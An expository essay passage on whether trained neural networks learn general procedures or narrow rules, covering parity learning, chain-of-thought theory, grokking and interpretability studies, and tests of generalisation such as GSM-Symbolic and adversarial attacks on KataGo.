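Ordinary training starts from random weights, which contain no procedure for solving equations. Abbe and Sandon tested this with pictures of 13-by-13 grids of randomly black or white squares, labeled by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. They used SGD to train a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 pictures. It learned all the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. A program that solves equations would need only slightly more than 169 examples to learn the rule.

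Networks do much better when the label depends on only a few bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parity functions of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. Nothing built into the networks specified that only a few bits mattered. The researchers varied the architecture, the random starting weights, the measure of error and the batch size. For each of the 15 main architectures and every combination of the other settings, some step size led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs.

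The error usually stayed flat for most of the training and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues found several signs that SGD was making steady progress during the flat period rather than searching at random. In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, whereas a random search sometimes would. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples took similar amounts of time. The weights also changed steadily while the error was flat.

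They explain this progress by calculating the first gradient for a single unit. Suppose the bits are coded as +1 and −1, all the weights start at 1, and the unit outputs the sum of its inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the measure of error rewards outputs that agree with the label, the slope for each weight is, apart from its sign, the average of

label × that input × (1 if the sum is at least zero, otherwise 0).

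The label is a product of *k* bits. Multiplying it by one of those bits cancels that bit and leaves a product of *k* − 1 bits, while multiplying it by any other bit gives a product of *k* + 1 bits. Shorter products correlate more strongly with the sign of the sum, so the weights on the relevant inputs have larger slopes. With 31 inputs and a product of 2 bits, the slope is about 0.072 for the 2 relevant weights and 0.0025 for the other 29. A single unit's gradient therefore shows which inputs matter, even though the unit cannot compute parity.

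The signal weakens quickly as the product gets longer. For 4 bits out of 31, the relevant slopes are about 0.0025 and the others about 0.0003, so training needs far more examples to tell them apart. The number of steps in the experiments grew roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of *k*. This is close to the best that gradient descent can do on any architecture if the gradients contain a fixed amount of noise. The number of steps is manageable for small products, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 bits from 1,000. The scaling also got worse at larger *n*, and the proofs cover only some of the settings that worked in the experiments.

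Random starting weights therefore don't restrict SGD to patterns a single unit could learn. But SGD finds a hidden combination only when the gradient singles out its parts, and for large combinations this signal is too weak to use.

### Showing the intermediate steps

A teacher can provide the missing signal by showing the steps between the question and the answer. In Rumelhart and colleagues' network for the voltage problem, the network has to learn when its hidden unit should come on. If each training example also includes that unit's correct output, the problem splits into two easy ones. One unit can learn to predict that output from the inputs, and another can learn the answer from the inputs and that output.

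*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) extended this idea to any function that a program can compute efficiently. Such a function can be computed by a circuit of gates that each compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. If the training text lists every gate's output in order, a single unit can learn to predict each output from the tokens before it. After training, the model writes out the gate values itself and ends with the answer. A model can learn even the cipher this way, because a full record of the calculation shows what the key does at every step.

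For a parity function of 15 bits out of 30, the text could give the parity of the first two chosen bits, then combine that with the third, and so on for 14 steps. Each step combines two of the bits already in the text. The first step has 435 possible pairs and the last has 903, so the learner faces 14 small searches instead of one search among 155 million possible sets. Combining more bits at each step would shorten the text but make learning harder. With up to five bits per step, four steps would be enough, but the first would have 142,506 possible sets. Malach calls the number of tokens that a task requires its length complexity, and shows that designers can trade it against the amount of computation.

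In 2024, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki applied the idea to transformers. They proved that a simple one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if the training data supply the correct intermediate parities.

Malach also tested the approach on multiplying four-digit numbers. He trained a network without attention on fully worked calculations, and it got 96.9 per cent of new products exactly right. GPT-4, a far larger general model from the same year, had scored 5.3 per cent in an earlier test. The comparison mainly shows how much the worked steps help, since GPT-4 had no special training for this task. But the architecture also mattered, because a small transformer trained on the same kind of data got only 72 per cent of individual digits right.

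The paper's title calls these models universal learners, but in a weaker sense than in Abbe and Sandon's theorem. Somebody has to produce the steps, and producing a program's steps usually requires already having the program. Malach acknowledges that the difficulty of learning remains and that long sequences of steps may be hard or impossible to obtain. When a human expert has to write them, the work is a form of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, though a smaller one than McDermott faced, because the expert works through examples instead of having to state general rules.

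### Learning from answers alone

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) compares training on full chains of thought with training on final answers alone. Malach's analysis uses a separate predictor for each position in the text, so a longer chain requires more examples. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the model uses the same parameters for every token, as language models do. The learner therefore has to find only one function, however many times the model applies it.

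The VC dimension of a function class measures its size as the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. The tape-drive unit, with two inputs, has a VC dimension of 3. It can label three corners of a square in all eight ways, but it can't produce the labels in the voltage problem, which uses all four corners. If the function for the next token comes from a class with VC dimension *d* and each answer takes *T* steps, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows as follows.

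| What the training data show | Growth in the number of examples |
|---|---|
| Only the answers | At most *d* × *T*, and some classes need this many |
| Every step (Joshi and colleagues) | At most *d* × log *T* |
| Every step (Hanneke and colleagues) | No growth with *T* |

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved the result in the last row in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. If *d* is 100 and each answer takes 1,000 steps, training on answers alone could require on the order of 100,000 examples. If the training data shows every step, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the length of the chain. They also found that the number needed with answers alone grows more slowly for some classes of functions, and that almost any growth rate between constant and linear in *T* occurs for some class.

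The number of examples may not be the main obstacle. A real network stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so it can compute only finitely many functions. Joshi and colleagues show that the number of examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions, even if the examples omit the intermediate steps, and regardless of the chain's length. For a million parameters of 16 bits each, the base-2 logarithm is at most 16 million.

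Computation is a greater difficulty. When the steps are visible, every token is a separate training example for the same function, so a computer that can efficiently fit a function to these examples can learn the whole task efficiently. When only the answers are visible, the computer also has to work out the missing steps. Joshi and colleagues show that this can be infeasible even for simple classes, and the cipher has the same difficulty.

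When a model trains on problems with checkable answers, as LeCun described, it has to produce useful steps on its own. It can do so if it already gets some problems right, because training can then reinforce the steps that led to the right answers. If it succeeds only by chance, as it would for the parity of 15 unknown bits, checking its answers provides almost no information about which steps to reinforce.

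### Inputs longer than the training examples

None of these guarantees covers longer inputs. Joshi and colleagues fix the number of steps and assume that test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. A model that meets their conditions could still fail on 40-bit strings after training on 30-bit strings. One layer of Malach's multiplication network, for example, has separate weights for each of 307 positions in the text, so it has no weights for the extra positions in a longer calculation.

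Many transformers have a milder form of this problem. Some designs add a learned list of numbers to each token to mark its position. If no training text is longer than 100 tokens, the list for position 101 never affects the error, so its slope is zero and it keeps its random starting values. The network in Marcus's copying experiment failed to learn the last digit for a similar reason. Designs that represent distances between tokens avoid untrained lists, but the model can still learn a rule that depends on the lengths it was trained on.

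Written steps help only if the same rule applies at every length. When a model calculates parity one bit at a time, each step combines the previous result with the next bit, so the arithmetic is always the same. But the model also has to find the next bit, and a method that works among 30 bits may fail among 300. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed that transformers tend to handle longer inputs when a short program, written in a language that mirrors a transformer's operations, solves the task at every length. Guided by this idea, they added markers that made the next item easier to find, which greatly improved results on addition and parity.

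*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Xinting Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the proposal into a theorem. The theorem states that, for a certain family of tasks, a transformer trained on long enough examples will also be correct on longer ones. It assumes an idealised training procedure that chooses the simplest transformer that fits the data, by a particular measure of simplicity. In experiments with ordinary training, the theory predicted fairly well on which tasks transformers would generalise to longer inputs. Nobody has proved that gradient descent follows the idealised procedure, so the theorem explains which general solutions would be simple enough to be preferred, but not how training finds them.

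### What a designer can choose

A designer can change the architecture to suit a task. Barak and colleagues trained a single unit whose output rises and falls like a wave as its input increases, and it learned parity functions of a few bits. Parity also alternates as the number of 1s increases, so the shape of the unit already contains part of the answer. But for parities of large sets of bits, the lower bound on noisy gradient descent applies to every architecture.

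Starting weights can range from random numbers to Abbe and Sandon's complete learning algorithm. Practical methods fall in between. Welper mentions transfer learning, which starts with weights from a related task, and meta-learning, which searches for weights that a single training step can adapt to a new problem. Language models use transfer learning when they are trained on general text and then on mathematics or programming. In these methods, earlier training supplies some of the knowledge that Abbe and Sandon built in by hand.

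The distribution of the inputs also matters, even if the target function stays the same. Suppose each of the 30 bits is 0 nine times out of ten instead of half the time. The parity of 15 of them then correlates weakly with each of those 15 bits and not with the others. Tens of thousands of examples are enough to detect this, so finding the 15 bits becomes easy instead of hopeless.

A designer cannot choose whether a task has an efficient learning algorithm, and often cannot predict which of these changes will help. Few people can explain how they recognise a face, but a network can learn to do it by gradient descent because partial features are useful. Long multiplication has fewer useful partial features, but people can write out the steps. The hardest tasks for gradient descent are those where a partial solution scores no better than none and nobody yet knows the steps.

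## Do trained networks hold general procedures or many narrow rules?

A network that answers every training question correctly may still have learned a set of narrow rules rather than a general procedure. For example, it may have learned one limit for one master tape drive and another for two, instead of a single ratio that covers both. If large networks mostly learn this way, they are almost literally expert systems, except that they learn their rules from data.

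Researchers can look inside a trained network for general procedures or narrow rules. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what calculation a network performs from its weights and its activations, the numbers its units produce. To test an explanation, researchers change part of the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Removing a part for this purpose is called ablation.

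### Addition on a circle

The clearest case of a general procedure comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on tasks like this often begin to answer new questions correctly long after memorising the training examples, a phenomenon they named grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their clock has 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained a single-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 follows 7. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through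 the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent.

By then the network was doing trigonometry. Its method has three steps, shown here for 100 + 20.

1. It turns each number into an angle by multiplying it by *k*/113 of a full turn, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 14, the number 100 becomes 12 full turns and 44/113 of another, and 20 becomes 2 full turns and 54/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, for which full turns make no difference.

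2. It adds the two angles. Since it has only their sines and cosines, it uses the identities cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The result is the sine and cosine of 98/113 of a turn.

3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes the cosine of the difference between this angle and the angle of *c*. The cosine is 1 if the angles match and less if they don't. The correct answer is 7, because 120 − 113 = 7, and its angle is 7 × 14/113, or 98/113 of a turn.

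One frequency does not reliably single out the answer. With *k* = 14, the number 15 has almost the same angle as 7, and its cosine is 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the cosines. If all five count equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues found evidence of this method throughout the network. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The connections from these units to the output consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The researchers then altered the network and measured its error, which was about 0.00000024 before the changes.

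| Change to the network | Effect on its error |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 hidden units with their formulas | Rises by 3 per cent |
| Remove every other frequency from the output | Falls by 70 per cent |
| Keep only the part of the hidden layer that matches the ten patterns | Falls by 50 per cent |
| Remove the part that matches the ten patterns | Rises to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing |

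Removing everything the trigonometric account left out slightly reduced the network's error. These reductions are the most convincing results, because the removal would have increased the error if the account were only a loose description.

### From a table to a procedure

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track how it formed by measuring, at each stage of training, how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it gradually came to use the algorithm on the training pairs, although its error on new pairs hardly changed. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. As in Barak and colleagues' parity experiments, the sudden improvement followed a long period of hidden progress.

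The network already had the training pairs right before the algorithm replaced the memorised table, so a better fit to the training data does not explain the change. Nanda and colleagues attribute it to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Under weight decay, a weight persists only if it keeps reducing the error. A memorised table needs some weight for every pair, whereas the algorithm uses the same weights for all pairs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly divides the network's machinery into a memorising part and a generalising part, and hypothesises that only these two matter for this task.

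Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked, or moved from memorizing the training pairs to solving new ones, without weight decay or some other constraint on the weights. When the networks had more training pairs, they learned to solve new pairs at the same time as the training pairs. Whether a network ended up with a lookup table or a general procedure therefore depended on its designers' choices, even though it could represent both.

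Those choices also affect which procedure it learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that different training settings produce different circuits for the same sums. Simple networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for a clock of 113 hours, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The trigonometry keeps appearing, though. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator trained to do modular addition with pictures in place of symbols. The generator also grokked, and its activations fit the same trigonometric identities.

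### Arithmetic in language models

Full-size language models are much harder to analyze. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activations that represented Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced these with the activations for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The step from state to capital therefore worked on whichever state it was given, as a subroutine would.

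The same study found a less tidy method for 36 + 59. One part is a rough rule, cited in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), that a number around 40 plus a number around 50 is around 92. Another part computes the last digit of the sum, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

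In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined arithmetic in four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They give the most detail on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. They gave it prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem. A component mattered if this shifted the model's answer towards the answer to the other problem. They found a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it could solve. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, and the later layers produce the answer.

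Within each of those later layers, about 200 units, or 1.5 per cent, accounted for nearly all of the layer's effect on the answer. Many responded to a recognisable pattern. One responded strongly to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. A computer program compared the 3,200 most important units for each operation with a list of such patterns and found a match for 91 per cent of the units.

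A few such rules can determine an answer. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one unit boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers from 120 to 165, and a third boosts answers ending in 8. 158 is the only answer that all three boost. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because each rule is crude and the order of the rules doesn't matter.

The model strongly resembles an expert system. Each unit has a condition and a conclusion, like a rule in R1. But R1 carried out one rule at a time, while the model's units act together, each adding a little evidence. This is closer to MYCIN, whose rule about *Bacteroides* supported its conclusion with a strength of only 0.7. The model has thousands of important units for each operation, compared with R1's 772 rules, and about 45 per cent of those units matter only for that operation.

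Nikankin and colleagues tested the explanation by switching units off. When they removed all the units of one type, accuracy on the sums that fit the type's condition fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still got many answers right, partly because other rules supported the same answer. When the researchers instead removed units of every type that applied to a given sum, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia, another of the four models, removing 25 units per layer was enough to bring accuracy almost to zero.

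Pythia's developers saved copies of the model during training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also look for something like grokking, but they found none. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic already did it mainly with these rules, and the final set built up gradually from there. No general algorithm replaced them, at least by the end of that training run.

The language model's arithmetic differs less from modular addition than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. In Nanda and colleagues' network, no single frequency identifies the answer either. Each of five frequencies gives partial evidence, and the network picks the number with the most combined support. Rules about size and final digits could likewise determine every answer below 1,000 if each applied wherever it should. But the language model's rules have gaps. For example, a unit may respond to most problems that start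 with an even number but miss 226 − 68. When Llama 3 got a problem wrong, many rules still applied, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge two limits of the study. They chose the list of patterns by looking at the units, so it reflects what people find recognisable. The schoolbook method of subtraction works on separate digits, which these models do not receive, so a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something different. Another group had already found sines and cosines in a language model's addition. Nikankin and colleagues regard these as one part of a more complicated mechanism.

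### Orbits without gravity

A model can also be accurate at one task without having learned the principle that would help with others. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

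Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further on small sets of examples for new tasks, whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that matter in Newton's mechanics. A model that used these quantities would give similar answers for situations in which their values were similar. This model often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

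They also trained it to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. To see what law the predictions followed, the researchers used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For five different samples of solar systems, it returned five different formulas, all of them wrong. Three did not include distance at all. When a simpler learner received the masses and distances directly, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

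The obvious objection is that the model didn't need the law of gravity to predict the orbits. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, and Kepler's geometry was enough. A network that can continue any ellipse has a general procedure for its task. The experiment shows only that if the network has such a procedure, it doesn't use Newton's law of gravity.

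A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the model could not have worked out the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by adding the force at two moments in each test system to the training data. The masses stay constant within a system, so the model only had to learn how force changes with distance. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula was again wrong, with force falling off exponentially with distance, so missing information does not fully explain the failure.

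The five formulas are weaker evidence that the network contains five laws. Software that searches for formulas will return one even when the predictions follow no law, and in that case a different sample will give a different formula. Vafa and colleagues say only that the model behaves as if it constructs a new law for each sample.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn about as much of the board as they need to tell which moves are legal, which is all that predicting the next move requires. The researchers took models trained to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves, and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often had pieces of the wrong colour or in the wrong place, but the legal moves were frequently the same as on the real board.

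Othello also shows that a network can be general at one level and piecemeal at another. As Kumar and colleagues recount, one team found that a transformer trained on lists of moves learned to represent the state of the board, and another found that it updates this representation with many local rules. One rule is roughly that if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. A person needs only one rule for flipping pieces anywhere on the board. The network has something like Darwiche's map, but it builds that map using narrow rules like those McDermott might have written.

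Designers can steer a network towards the right law. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits. This approach requires someone to know the laws of motion first. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the ordinary transformer's failure as still unclear and examines the transformer's inductive biases for an explanation.

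### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that behave identically but work differently inside. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Visitors chose one or more favourites from 15 pictures, and a program made variations on them by changing the networks' weights and occasionally adding units. One line of pictures eventually led to a skull.

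The second network had the same layout as the first but started from new random weights. The researchers trained it by SGD to reproduce the skull, which it did almost exactly. Because the task consists only of the pixels in one picture, they could compare the two networks on every possible input, which nobody could do for a language model.

Each unit's output can also be displayed as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the picture becomes symmetric only at the final layer, and changing any weight distorts it in a meaningless way.

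Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network has separate machinery for things that follow one principle, such as the two halves of a face. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones. They compare it to badly written software, "filled with 'if' statements for every possible case". They argue that the internal organisation matters even when the network draws the right picture, because a network that represents symmetry once can draw a new face more easily than one that has learned each half separately.

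The trained network might look disorganised only because it spreads each feature over many units. The researchers checked for this by looking at combinations of units and by changing many weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the Picbreeder network still produced sensible variations.

A more serious problem is that the comparison is uneven. People chose the ancestors of the Picbreeder skull over many generations, and a symmetric, face-like shape appeared long before the skull did. The other network was trained on a single picture, and its training didn't reward using symmetry. Learning symmetry once would be much more useful to a network that had to draw thousands of faces. Kumar and colleagues suggest training such a network but don't claim to know what would happen.

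In an earlier experiment, researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary method but set a particular image as the goal instead of having people choose along the way. The resulting networks were considerably larger than the original Picbreeder networks that drew the same images. This suggests that aiming directly at a fixed target leads to untidy solutions whatever the search method, so gradient descent may not be the main cause either.

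For language models, Kumar and colleagues have to rely mostly on the models' behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but each time it answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It apparently lacked a single procedure for adding every kind of object. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues note that it may have unified its procedures, or it may have enough separate ones to cover more cases. Correct answers alone cannot show which is true, so the hypothesis is difficult to refute by testing a model's answers.

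### Is training a search for programs?

The 2026 LessWrong essay that describes deep learning as program synthesis is more optimistic about what training finds. It proposes that gradient descent tends to arrive at simple programs, much as Solomonoff induction would, although gradient descent adjusts the network's weights gradually and never lists candidate programs. The essay defines a program as any calculation built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. This excludes a table of answers, which handles every complete input separately.

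Besides modular addition, the essay relies on a 2020 study in which Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections between layers of InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. A unit that responds to dogs' heads receives strong input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A unit for cars combines input from detectors for wheels, windows and bodywork. Unlike the trained skull network, InceptionV1 reuses its parts, so the same edge and curve detectors contribute to many of the thousand categories it can name.

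The essay also argues indirectly that the tasks networks learn must have some special structure, because no practical network could approximate an arbitrary function of a million pixels. It proposes that these tasks break down into simple steps. This is plausible, but it concerns the tasks more than the networks. A network may use a large collection of partial rules for a task that a short program could perform, as the language models did for subtraction. The author accepts that the known examples could be exceptions.

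A commenter who had studied program synthesis objected that the essay's claim seemed to be only that programs are a kind of function. The author agreed that such a claim would be trivial. Fitting a polynomial to data is also function approximation, but nobody expects the coefficients to form an algorithm. The essay's claim is about which functions deep learning finds and how it builds them.

The commenter also disliked the name "program synthesis". It already refers to an established field in which researchers search for programs in restricted languages, and trying every program in turn is one of its standard methods. The author had used the term for nearly the opposite. After rereading the essay with "Solomonoff induction" in its place, the commenter found the idea almost obvious, but expected training to find a fairly simple solution and not the simplest one. Networks should resemble living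 things or programs produced by simulated evolution, which are modular in many ways but also full of strange connections and weak points.

That qualification fits the evidence better than the strong form of the hypothesis. Davis's description of deep learning as function approximation is also correct, and it conflicts with the essay only if it means the weights have no meaningful organisation. Nanda and colleagues showed that weights can be meaningfully organised. But Llama 3 did not learn a clean procedure for subtracting whole numbers below 1,000, despite training on an enormous amount of text.

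### What an unreadable network can hide

Nobody has deciphered most of what is inside a large network. The essay's author argues that this is not evidence against networks containing programs, because researchers may be using the wrong tools. The author compares their situation to a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the chip from an early Atari games console. For example, they disabled transistors one at a time and recorded which games stopped working. They learned very little about how the chip worked, even though it was running programs.

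*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives an example of this in a neural network. Small networks also grok modular multiplication, but earlier researchers who looked for frequencies found that the networks used all of them, and concluded that the method was different from the one for addition and harder to interpret. The paper attributes the apparent mess to the use of frequencies suited to addition instead of the version suited to multiplication.

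On a clock with seven hours, repeatedly multiplying by 3, starting from 1, gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. The exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into addition. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ on this clock, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 after one full turn. When the paper's analysis arranged the numbers by their discrete logarithms, a few frequencies stood out and the units fell into clear groups, so the network was adding angles on a circle here too.

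A network that looks disorganised may therefore be running a tidy procedure. But people knew that the Atari chip ran programs because engineers had designed it to, whereas whether a trained network runs one is the question at issue. If every unreadable network counts as a program that nobody has deciphered yet, no result could count against the hypothesis.

The argument is also weaker against the study of language models' arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found particular rules, rather than merely failing to find order, and removing those rules changed the answers they expected it to change. The rules could still turn out to be parts of a neater algorithm, as the separate frequencies are in modular addition. But anyone proposing such an algorithm would also have to explain why a rule sometimes fails to respond to a sum that meets its condition.

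Interpretability researchers often train a simple classifier to read a fact from a network's activations, such as the position of the pieces in Othello. Vafa and colleagues point out that success doesn't prove that the network uses the fact. The result also depends on how the researcher describes the board. Classifiers gave different results when pieces were labelled as black or white than when they were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's.

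Ablation is better evidence because it tests causes, but its results apply only to the inputs the researchers tried. Nikankin and colleagues identified their circuit using only sums that the model got right. Nanda and colleagues could test all 12,769 pairs, which is partly why their result is so clear. Their network has roughly 225,000 parameters, and the smaller Llama 3 model is about 35,000 times as large. They report that even their small network took a great deal of manual work to analyze, and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this one task.

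We can test whether a network reuses a procedure without deciphering the whole network. If a model has one procedure for adding objects, then altering the part that adds pencils should also change its sums of ducks. If it uses a separate procedure for each, its sums of ducks should stay the same. Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California was a test of this type, and the model passed. Vafa and colleagues' extra training on forces was a looser test, which their model failed.

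## Do trained networks cope with problems unlike their training data?

The swap of Texas for California tested what happens inside a model, but most tests of generality assess only its answers. Researchers change a problem that a model can already solve, or invent one that it cannot have seen, and check whether it succeeds. For example, a network trained on orders with one or two master tape drives could be tested on an order with three.

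### Changing a familiar problem

For a few months after its release in late 2022, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. It was giving the answer to the familiar trick question, which compares one kilo of each. Chollet's textbook, Deep Learning with Python, likens a language model to a database that returns the stored item closest to the query. Another of his examples asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has three brothers and two sisters. The answer is three, because Alice is one of them. Models usually got this right with numbers that are common in online versions of the riddle, but often got it wrong with other numbers.

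In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made such changes systematically in a test called GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and new numbers did more harm than new names. Irrelevant details did the most damage. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, which makes 190. When the problem added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, some models subtracted five. Details like this cost the worst-affected model about 65 percentage points, and they cost o1-preview, an early reasoning model, about 17. (Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer.)

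These results come from models that companies replaced long ago, and they fit more than one explanation. A model would do worse with new numbers if it had memorised the original problems, but also if it had learned the method and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes. A child used to school problems might also subtract the five, because nearly every number in those problems matters.

Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers, led by Parshin Shojaee, followed this in 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which the General Problem Solver could already solve. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, but the same short procedure works for every size. The models solved small towers but failed almost every time at around ten discs. Near that point they also wrote shorter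 chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Including the procedure in the question did not help.

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replied that the test itself caused some of the failures. A 15-disc tower takes 32,767 moves to solve. At ten tokens per move, listing them would take about 330,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. In another puzzle, the models had to ferry pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this puzzle has no solution, but the test still counted the models as failing it. In Lawsen's preliminary trials, models succeeded on the 15-disc tower when they had to write a program for it instead of listing every move.

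Small errors might explain the failures at ten discs, which need only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, too few to reach the output limit. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete all 1,023 in only about 36 per cent of attempts. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues gave a language model one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. Their system completed a 20-disc tower, with 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The researchers had supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so the result shows that a model can apply the rule reliably but not that it can organise the whole task.

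### A losing strategy that beats a champion

Games allow a stricter test, because an opponent can look for weaknesses. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, discusses AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It had the equivalent of 200 years of practice, but the first version could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it had trained on. Even weak human players can handle a new map. In some matches AlphaStar misjudged whether it was winning and began to play erratically. Sublime compares this with an "old school" AI in a situation its decision tree doesn't cover.

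The unfamiliar maps mainly show that AlphaStar's training was narrow, and DeepMind's later version played all three races, using a separate network for each. KataGo's losses are harder to dismiss. KataGo plays Go better than any human, and had played millions of games against itself on the standard board. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

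In Go, players capture a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the method and, without a computer's help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

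Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, attributes this failure to the class of functions the network can represent. The concept of a group is recursive, because a stone belongs to a group if it touches a stone already in the group. A short program can loop from neighbour to neighbour until it has found every stone. A network with a fixed number of layers has no such loop, so Russell argues that it learns fragments of the concept that work for some shapes and sizes of group and fail for others.

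His argument resembles Minsky and Papert's point about connected figures. But a Go board has only 361 points, so a large enough network could follow any group on it. KataGo's network may instead fail because it passes information from stone to stone. The information could then travel all the way round a ring, causing the network to count the ring's empty points twice. In that case, the network could compute the correct function, but training would have missed it because large rings rarely occur in ordinary games.

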